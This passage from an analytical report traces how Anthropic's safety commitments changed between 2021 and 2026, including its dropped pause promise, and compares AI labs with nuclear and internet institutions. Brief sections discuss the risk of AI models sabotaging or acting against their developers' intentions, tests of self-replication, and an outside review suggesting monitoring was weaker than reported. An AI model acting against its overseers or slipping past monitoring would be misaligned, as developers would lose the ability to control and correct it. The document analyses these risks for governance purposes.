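Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2023 it made a promise to pause that, unlike OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence, did not depend on other laboratories agreeing. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, but the same year it also refused a demand from the US Defense Department, held back a powerful model and delayed training the next one.

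### What the founders wrote

In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million to build AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had led safety work at OpenAI. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) attributes the group's split from OpenAI to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft.

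Anthropic gave its reasons at more length in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its founders thought that some dangers would appear only in the largest models and that some safety techniques worked only on large models, so safety researchers needed to have such models. They acknowledged that this could speed up the technology they feared. Anthropic generally did not publish research that made models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

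Anthropic had also acted on this concern by using its first Claude model, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Holding back was costly, although nobody knew in advance how large the market would be.

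These statements covered publishing research and the timing of one release. Even the company's critics have not found a written promise never to build the most capable model.

### What people say they heard

Several people nevertheless came away from conversations with Amodei believing that such a promise existed. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, reportedly thought the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. A writer who talked with Amodei in October 2022 remembered a more detailed plan, in which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for a competitor to move first.

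In 2023 Amodei also told interviewers that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration in AI and should not be racing ahead. But in an investor document leaked that year, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Defenders point out that a company could build a large lead in private and still release cautiously. At least one employee recalls that, before he joined, he understood the strategy as thinking carefully about each release, not as staying behind.

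The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its competitors' models. By 2026 it was releasing some of the most capable models in the world, so it no longer showed the restraint that Moskovitz and others described. Whether it broke a commitment depends on private conversations that nobody can now check. The belief that it would show this restraint did help Anthropic attract staff and supporters who worried about a race, and several of them complain that the company never corrected it.

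### The promise of 2023

The written policy is much easier to judge. Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require stricter precautions for deadlier organisms. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. It set capability thresholds and required safeguards for each one before the company went further.

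Anthropic placed its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2, meaning that they showed only early signs of danger. A model would reach level 3 if it did either of two things:

- It substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offered.
- It succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

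Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal it and even a hostile state would find stealing it expensive. The company could release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

Because a model can become more capable during training, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model reached a dangerous level. It measured growth in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. The tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level, and staff would repeat them at every fourfold increase. A model just below the trigger level at one test could therefore grow to almost four times that level before the next, or about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

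Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would use this exception only after consulting governments.

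Anthropic advertised the promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The company said it was adopting the rules unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

### Looser in stages

Anthropic changed the rules several times before it dropped the pause. In October 2024 it reported on its first year under the policy and admitted some small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the rules more flexible. It then extended the interval between tests from three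 months to six and removed the sixfold figure.

In a more important change that month, Anthropic replaced its narrow exception for emergencies with a much wider one, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. This reversed the 2023 footnote, but Anthropic did not list it among the notable changes in its changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

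Anthropic's 2025 revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In March it added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme, but dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. That month it also activated level 3 safeguards for the first time, though it was not sure that its new model had crossed the threshold requiring them.

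### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strongest protections, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, into the list for the industry, explaining that it could not commit to them alone. It also dropped its general promise to pause. It kept its existing level 3 protections as a minimum, so the change weakened its future obligations but not its current ones.

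Under the previous version of the policy, if a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming hard to be confident about such judgements. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and had only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic removed the threshold because its models were approaching it. Anthropic's best answer is that it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and that the new rules would require similar reports on all its public models.

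These Risk Reports were one of three main additions. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any riskier ones it uses internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the dangers. Second, it must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and grade its own progress towards them. The third addition is review by outside experts, who can see nearly everything in a Risk Report, including what the public version leaves out. Anthropic must commission a review only if a model crosses the new research threshold and the public report omits important information, though it intends to seek reviews sooner. In 2023 it had written, without those conditions, that it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

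In an appendix, Anthropic set out how competitors affect its duties:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

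The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when careless competitors are close behind, which is the situation the company says it fears. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover.

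The July version also narrowed the research threshold that triggers outside review. Suppose AI progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain each year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain, and would cross the threshold if AI was a likely cause. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI models doing research only kept progress at ninefold when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold, because the overall pace would not have accelerated. It argued that the threshold was meant to catch runaway self-improvement. A separate trigger applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost.

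### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with successes. The company had built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger that would persuade governments to act, and this did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and better models had appeared before it finished. The US government had also shifted its focus to competition and growth.

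Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its future standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

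Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that if admitting a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop for years, its staff had an incentive to find that it had not. He thought removing this penalty would produce more honest reports. He added that a company pausing alone would now look alarmist and please its competitors, some of which would treat the pause as an opportunity.

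Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise that people had relied on when they chose where to work and whom to support. One says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, though he wished the policy's first version had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's own publicity weakens this defence, because it had singled out the pause as the policy's most notable feature. However, the first version openly allowed the board to amend the policy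 after consulting the company's trust, so a careful reader knew that it could change.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. They saw three options for Anthropic: it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use its exception to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because a promise that nobody intends to keep encourages a company to understate danger, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right about that, their argument is sound, but the promise was never worth as much as the public thought. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding anything in return, and they noted that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

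### Was it drift?

Anthropic wrote its earliest clear limit in 2023, and its board removed it in 2026. No outside body could block the decision. The limit had not yet forced a pause, and the company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. So nobody can say whether Anthropic would have paused when the limit required it.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy rest on things it had learned. By 2026 it knew far more about how poorly tests measure danger, which justified rewriting the tests. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for more caution, as Anthropic had decided in May 2025. It does not explain why a company should stop promising to pause. Anthropic had also learned that the government was less willing to act than it had hoped, which made a pause less useful as an alarm.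 The difficulty of the highest safeguards was less of a surprise, because the policy's first version had warned that they might need research breakthroughs.

Anthropic dropped the pause mainly because of competition, which it had written in 2023 was no excuse. Since then, the company itself had changed from a small laboratory with one modest product to a leader with a great deal to lose by stopping. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) puts its value at $380 billion that spring, and the founders who made the decision held large stakes. Dropping the pause therefore meets the test for drift. It is a milder case than the permit for the Lagoona Beach reactor, where officials kept their rule and ignored it, because Anthropic changed its rule in public, gave reasons that others could attack, and added duties to disclose.

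New recruits do not explain the change, since Kaplan and Amodei are founders. Michels's theory fits better, because the people who retreated were the leaders the company depended on. The appendix also lets outsiders check the rival argument. If Anthropic is sincere, it should slow down when it has a clear lead.

### The trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a more limited form of the control that OpenAI's non-profit holds. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic. After the November 2026 share offering, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters.

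When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. It presented this as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that after the offering 75 per cent of the votes could dissolve the trust, and that the founders' votes counted as they do on general matters. Outside investors could not dissolve it against the founders' wishes, because they hold only 49.9 per cent of the votes between them. The founders, whom the trust is supposed to oversee, could dissolve it by winning over about half of the other votes.

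*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the same worry before the offering. It asked the company to publish the trust agreement, disclose how shareholders could change it, and confirm whether the trustees had elected any directors. A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review raised a more general doubt, questioning whether the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic would prevent "amoral drift". The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use this term for the way that companies with public-spirited owners can slide towards pursuing only profit once their shares are for sale, because each seller feels too small to affect the outcome.

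Anthropic argues that founders with a majority can accept a loss for safety without investors removing them, while the trust chooses most of the board. Since April 2026, the trustees can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. When Anthropic justifies a dangerous model mainly by pointing to other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve. But the trustees have only a consultative role when the board changes the policy itself. The trust was in place when Anthropic dropped the pause and did not prevent it.

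### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the week that Anthropic published version 3.0, it was also in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The department now wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human control. Amodei argued that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's terms.

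The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in either use but would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. This argument is serious because an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Anthropic replied that a supplier may decide what it sells, and that if the department did not want these uses, it would lose nothing by accepting the exceptions.

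On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

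This dispute is the strongest evidence that Anthropic will accept financial losses to keep a limit. The contract was small for a company of its size, but the designation threatened its sales to every firm that works for the military. Anthropic also benefited, because the dispute made Claude popular with the public. However, the limit restricted a customer, and keeping it did not require Anthropic to slow its own development.

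### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend. It found the practical gain in discovering new flaws much less clear.

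Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, although the announcement also advertised how powerful its models were. Its written rules did not require the restriction, since version 3.0 had dropped the earlier references to cyber operations. The company can therefore be stricter than its rules, but outsiders had no rule by which to predict the decision or judge when it should end. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models until July, so that withdrawal is not evidence of Anthropic's restraint.

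### An outside review

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. If so, this reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as the models improve.

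METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that the public version left out, it also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR grew out of a group that had helped to write the first version of the policy, but it was clearly willing to embarrass the company. The new disclosure system worked here in that an outsider saw confidential material and criticised it publicly, but the system did not oblige Anthropic to act on the criticism.

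### Six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as people intend. Amodei said that, unlike OpenAI's pause in September, the delay did not follow an incident. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

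No scenario in the appendix required Anthropic to do this, so the decision is evidence that the company still accepts some delay for safety, even though it no longer promises to. The delay is much less than the pause it promised in 2023, which would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. This time Anthropic chose the length itself and could end the delay whenever it liked.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waited. The estimate does not cover what the delay cost Anthropic, which nobody outside the company can yet calculate. It gives some support to Anthropic's argument that one company can achieve little by stopping alone. But six weeks is a short stop, and competitors had only days to respond before the forecasters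 published.

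## What separates the institutions that held from those that did not?

Anthropic decided on its own to delay for six weeks, as it had when it dropped its promise to pause. Most other institutions had less freedom because someone else funded them, supplied their expertise or could overrule them. The last column below shows whether there was an outside veto, meaning that someone who did not gain from a decision could block it.

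| Institution | Route to power | Outcome | Money | Expertise | Rivals | Outside veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | Statute | Drifted on reactor safety | Congress | Own laboratories, contractors | Soviet Union, Britain | Courts, used in 1971 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Statute | Mostly held until politicians intervened | Mostly industry fees | Own staff and research office | None | Courts |
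| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Agreement between governments | Held and grew stricter | Member governments | Own inspectors | None | None over its findings |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Utilities founded it | Held, as far as outsiders can tell | Utilities | Own staff, engineers on loan | None | NRC, over the plants, used in 1987 |
| German Greens | Coalition government | Held on reactors, slowly; gave up pacifism | Members, donors, state funds | Ministries, activists | Other parties | Constitutional court |
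| Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | Seat in negotiations | Compromised in 1994, then returned | Donors, including telephone companies | Own lawyers and engineers | Other campaign groups | None |
| RSA | Sold encryption | Drifted | Customers, the NSA | Own engineers, later NIST | Other software firms | None |
| NIST | Statute | Failed over Dual EC, then reformed | Congress | NSA, later open competitions | None | None |
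| Signal | Built the app | Held on private messages | Donations, a long loan | Own programmers | Larger messaging apps | None |
| ICANN | Government contract | Cut elected seats, later kept tighter limits | Domain name fees | Staff, industry volunteers | None | Commerce Department until 2016; California, used in 2020 |
| Internet Society | Won the .org contract | Tried to sell .org | .org fees | Its registry company | None | ICANN, used in 2020 |
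| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Companies adopted its standards | Held | Meeting fees, sponsors, Internet Society | Volunteers, many from companies | Other standards bodies | None |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Companies adopted its standards | Gave way on copy protection | Members' fees | Members' engineers | Browser makers acting alone | None |
| DeepMind | Built AI, then sold itself | Lost its main safeguards | Google | Own researchers | OpenAI and others | None that worked |
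| OpenAI | Built AI | Drifted, partly checked | Investors, customers | Own researchers | Google, Anthropic, xAI | Two attorneys general, used in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Built AI | Dropped its pause; refused the Defense Department | Investors, customers | Own researchers | OpenAI, Google | None over its safety policy |

On a generous reading, seven of these institutions held: the NRC, the IAEA, INPO, the Greens on nuclear power, the EFF, Signal and the IETF. Seven retreated, and ICANN and Anthropic partly held and partly retreated. No single column separates the two groups. Statutes created both the NRC, which held, and the AEC, which retreated. Signal and OpenAI also fell into different groups, though programmers at both built their own technology.

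### The theories against the cases

Michels expected institutions to retreat after they grew, with people they could not replace leading the retreat. OpenAI fits this account best, since nearly all its staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. But the AEC's workforce had barely grown when it approved the Lagoona Beach reactor, and Anthropic was already one of the largest AI companies when it risked sales by refusing the Defense Department.

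The theory that new recruits dilute an institution's aims fits RSA, where the engineers who had fought the NSA left and business managers signed the contract with the agency. It fails for all three AI companies, whose founders led the retreats. New recruits did change the Finnish Greens, but they feared climate change more than nuclear reactors and won an open vote.

There is little support here for Merton's prediction that officials would keep enforcing procedures after the procedures had stopped reducing danger. Critics of the NRC think it did this by regulating very small radiation doses, but the agency found that the science did not support declaring any dose safe. More often, institutions followed procedure and were still lax. ICANN, for example, collected thousands of objections to removing price limits on .org domains, then removed the limits.

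Selznick's account, in which an institution adjusts its stance to suit allies it needs, fits the AEC's treatment of private reactor builders and the W3C's treatment of browser makers. The IAEA is evidence against his account, because it contradicted the United States, its largest contributor, over Iraq.

Bernstein thought regulators began strict and became lenient, while Stigler's theory implies they were lenient from the start. The AEC was lenient in its first reactor cases, as Stigler's theory predicts. But the NRC, in its early years, withdrew its endorsement of a study favorable to the industry two months before Three Mile Island. The IAEA began with weak inspections and became stricter, which neither theory predicts.

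If leaders sincerely believe that rivals leave them no choice, their limits should loosen as rivals catch up and tighten as rivals fall back. The W3C, Google and Anthropic all loosened limits and cited competitors. Evidence of tightening is scarce, and nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project kept building the bomb after Germany was no longer a rival. Two cases count against the theory. The AEC's scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, and Anthropic delayed a training run with competitors close behind.

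### Mandates, money and rivals

Congress split the AEC because one agency was both promoting reactors and judging their safety. The IAEA has the same dual mandate but kept its original stance, probably because it had no reactors of its own for its inspectors to delay. AI companies are closer to the AEC's position, since their executives build a model, decide whether it is safe, and stand to lose from any delay.

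Institutions were harmed less than one might expect by taking money from the companies they restrained. Whether a funder can withdraw seems to matter more than who the funder is. In 2004 the NRC collected about 87 per cent of its budget from the companies it regulated, but they could not stop paying when it displeased them. OpenAI's investors could attach conditions to their money, and they asked for a new corporate structure.

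Expertise mattered most where an institution could not check the advice it received. NIST relied on the NSA to judge the NSA's own random number generator. The IETF also took advice from engineers who had reason to please their employers, but those engineers had to argue in public.

Rivalry is the factor most consistently associated with failure. The AEC, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each developed a technology in a race and weakened a limit. But NIST failed without any rival, and so did the Internet Society, which wanted to sell a monopoly. Signal kept its limits despite having much larger competitors, partly because it is run by a foundation with no shareholders.

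### Officials who move to industry

A limit can weaken when someone powerful removes the people who uphold it, as Truman's successors did with Oppenheimer and Trump did at the NRC. It can also weaken when officials soften while still in their posts because they hope to work for the companies they oversee. That hope could instead make them stricter if companies hire whoever knows the rules best.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both possibilities at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred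 the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28 per cent higher when the lawyer later joined a firm in the top quarter for such work rather than a typical one. deHaan and colleagues also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

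Their data began only once the SEC had filed charges, so it left out the cases the SEC chose not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before any litigation.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found the opposite among patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of just over a million applications to the US patent office. Law firms file most applications and like to hire former examiners. Within each technical specialty, the office assigns applications almost at random, so an examiner cannot easily pick out strong ones from a favoured firm.

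Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who saw good applications from a firm might then have wanted to work there, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at other firms in the future employer's postal district, where the examiner might also have hoped for a job. Examiners granted those firms 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents. They were more lenient in years when firms were hiring heavily. Later patents also cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the favoured inventions were weaker.

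The difference between the two jobs probably explains much of the disagreement. An SEC lawyer who wins a large public case demonstrates a skill that law firms will pay for. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that supervisors barely check, and refusing a patent does not impress potential employers. The studies also used different methods. The patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms, whereas the main SEC result compared different lawyers, so it could miss a lawyer who was tough in general but lenient with one firm.

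*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that companies appoint 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators after the rules that apply to them become markedly stricter. Strict rules therefore create jobs for people who understand them, which gives officials a selfish reason not to weaken the rules. An overseer of AI who mostly accepted or queried companies' private test results would be in a position more like the patent examiner's.

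### Companies that foundations own

OpenAI's non-profit foundation is an unusual owner for an American technology company, but in Denmark foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Usually a founder gave the company to the foundation late in life, and the foundation's directors now choose their own successors. The directors have no shares, and outsiders normally cannot remove them.

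Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, compared 110 companies owned by foundations. Companies that shared no more than two board members with their foundation earned 6.4 per cent on their assets, against 3.8 per cent for those that shared more. They also scored each company on six features that distance it from its foundation, such as separate offices. Each additional feature was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5 per cent.

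Companies' 1998 scores for board separation predicted their profits in 2003 to 2008, but their 1998 profits did not predict better scores later. This suggests that the link between separation and profits does not arise only because profitable companies can afford separate boards. The link disappeared when Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, but boards changed so little that this comparison was unlikely to detect one.

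Profit measures loyalty to the mission better here than it usually would, because the typical charter makes the company's continued success the foundation's first purpose and charity its second. Directors who let the company decline would be failing the founder. The study is therefore evidence about whether a board with no financial stake can hold a company to a charter, but not about what happens when the charter and profit conflict.

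OpenAI scores badly on this measure, since nine of its foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Danish companies did best when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors sat on both boards, and worse when none did, so OpenAI's defenders are right that some overlap keeps directors informed. But Danish savings banks did poorly with much more overlap. A 1988 law let them become companies under foundations, and required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Of 17 that converted, six survived to 2009, and parliament removed the requirement in 2011. The banks were already mediocre before they converted, so the overlap may not be the main reason so few survived.

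A closer test of mission is whether foundation-owned companies keep spending on social aims when money is short. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) matched listed companies by size and industry from 2003 to 2020 and found that foundation-owned ones had better environmental and social ratings. According to Copenhagen Business School, they kept up their environmental and social work during the 2008 financial crisis while other companies cut theirs. An earlier version of the study found that they did better than family firms but only "no worse" than investor-owned ones.

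Schröder and Thomsen (2025) caution in a companion paper, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, that founders do not choose foundation ownership at random. A founder who gives a company to a foundation may already have built one with aims beyond profit. Several foundations that own companies also funded the research.

### Specific rules and general aims

OpenAI kept its broad mission through every change of structure. ICANN's early promise of elected directors was more specific, so critics could count the missing seats. Specific limits can also be easier to defend. Germany's reactor allowances of 2000 had no closing dates, and a later government extended them by years, whereas the closing dates in the 2011 law slipped by three and a half months.

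But precise wording did not stop Anthropic from retreating from its promise to pause, or OpenAI from its promise of a fifth of its computing power. It made the retreats visible, which is useful to outsiders but may tempt companies to be vague next time.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compared 16 companies that made commitments to the White House from 2023 onward. It split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, Anthropic scored 80, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13.

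Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. The worst result was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The results section gives 22.9, but the individual scores imply 17.) Good security is expensive, the public cannot see it, and a careful company may reasonably refuse to describe it, so secrecy explains part of this gap.

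Other items, such as a promise to work on "advancing privacy", were worded so vaguely that they were almost impossible to fail or to judge. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the others. The forum may have helped, as INPO helped nuclear utilities, but all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so their practices may have fitted the commitments better from the start. A high score is also weak evidence that a company will make sacrifices for safety. In the year for which OpenAI scored highest, it disbanded the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power, and it proposed ending its non-profit's control.

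### Leaving and blocking

In these cases, threatening to leave worked mainly for the members and users whose departure would hurt the institution most. OpenAI's staff brought back Altman by threatening to quit. The W3C accommodated browser makers because they could have built copy protection without it, but the EFF's resignation did not change its decision. Charities could not easily abandon their .org addresses, so they needed someone else to stop the sale of the .org registry.

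ICANN blocked the .org sale in 2020 under pressure from California's attorney general. The table includes four such interventions by outsiders: they ruled against the AEC in an environmental case in 1971, closed Peach Bottom in 1987, and blocked the .org sale in 2020 and OpenAI's plan in 2025. Each intervention moved the institution back towards its original limits. This is the most encouraging pattern in the comparison, although the IETF and Signal kept their original stance without any outside veto.

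The power to block an institution's decisions is different from the power to direct it. The attorneys general could refuse OpenAI's plan but could not choose its chief executive. Presidents could dismiss the people in charge at the NRC and tell their replacements what to aim for, and they used that power to loosen the agency's limits. A judge or an attorney general may also decline to act, and the people who hold those offices change.

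### Few cases, and famous ones

Sixteen cases are too few to settle how much each of seven factors matters. Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations do not appear among the cases. The cases also overlap, which leaves closer to a dozen separate stories than sixteen. People left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and others founded OpenAI because of DeepMind. NIST and RSA failed over the same random number generator, and ICANN and the Internet Society were on opposite sides of one sale.

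The famous cases may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 100 institutions gained power over a dangerous technology and 30 of them drifted. If historians heard about 80 per cent of those that drifted but only 20 per cent of those that held, they would know of 24 that drifted and 14 that held, and would conclude that 63 per cent drift, about twice the true rate. The opposite bias can occur too, since an institution that drifts in secret may never be found out. The weakness the NSA hid in Dual EC became widely known only because Edward Snowden leaked documents.

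The record of vetoes is also incomplete. A veto that worked leaves evidence, such as a court ruling or a cancelled sale, but there is none when the threat of a veto was enough to make an institution behave, or when the holder never thought to use it.

Whether an institution held is also a matter of judgement. The Greens held if their aim was to close Germany's reactors, but retreated if it was to close them at once, as they demanded in 1980. Counting both the IETF and the EFF as institutions that held hides how much harder it was for the EFF. The IETF gave up little by refusing wiretaps, whereas the EFF risked much of its income by leaving Washington.

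### How far nuclear history applies to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The usual reasons for the comparison are that both technologies can do great good and great harm, and that rival states want both. Hatz also collected the usual objections. Critics say that AI is software, which is hard to detect and count, and that it changes faster than nuclear technology. They add that private companies developed AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and that no event has united opinion about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

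These differences weaken some lessons more than others. The IAEA's inspectors count uranium and plutonium, but nobody can count copies of a model the same way. One work that Hatz reviewed argues that inspectors could rely on tracking specialised chips instead, but another points out that a released model can spread without those chips.

Lessons about institutions depend less on physics. A regulator with a favourite project, or an adviser who cannot publish a warning, could appear in any industry. INPO's lesson applies only partly to AI. AI companies may share the blame for one another's accidents, as utilities did, but they compete for customers, which American utilities mostly did not.

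Speed may be the most serious difference. Congress took twenty years to undo the dual mandate it gave the AEC in 1954, while Anthropic wrote and withdrew its promise to pause within two and a half years. Private ownership of AI matters less than it did, since the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for several weeks in 2026.

Hatz thinks the nuclear analogy can be useful without being close, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. Some of the reviewed works also caution that nobody can rerun history without the institution in question, which applies to every case here.

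### Gaining power in order to use it carefully

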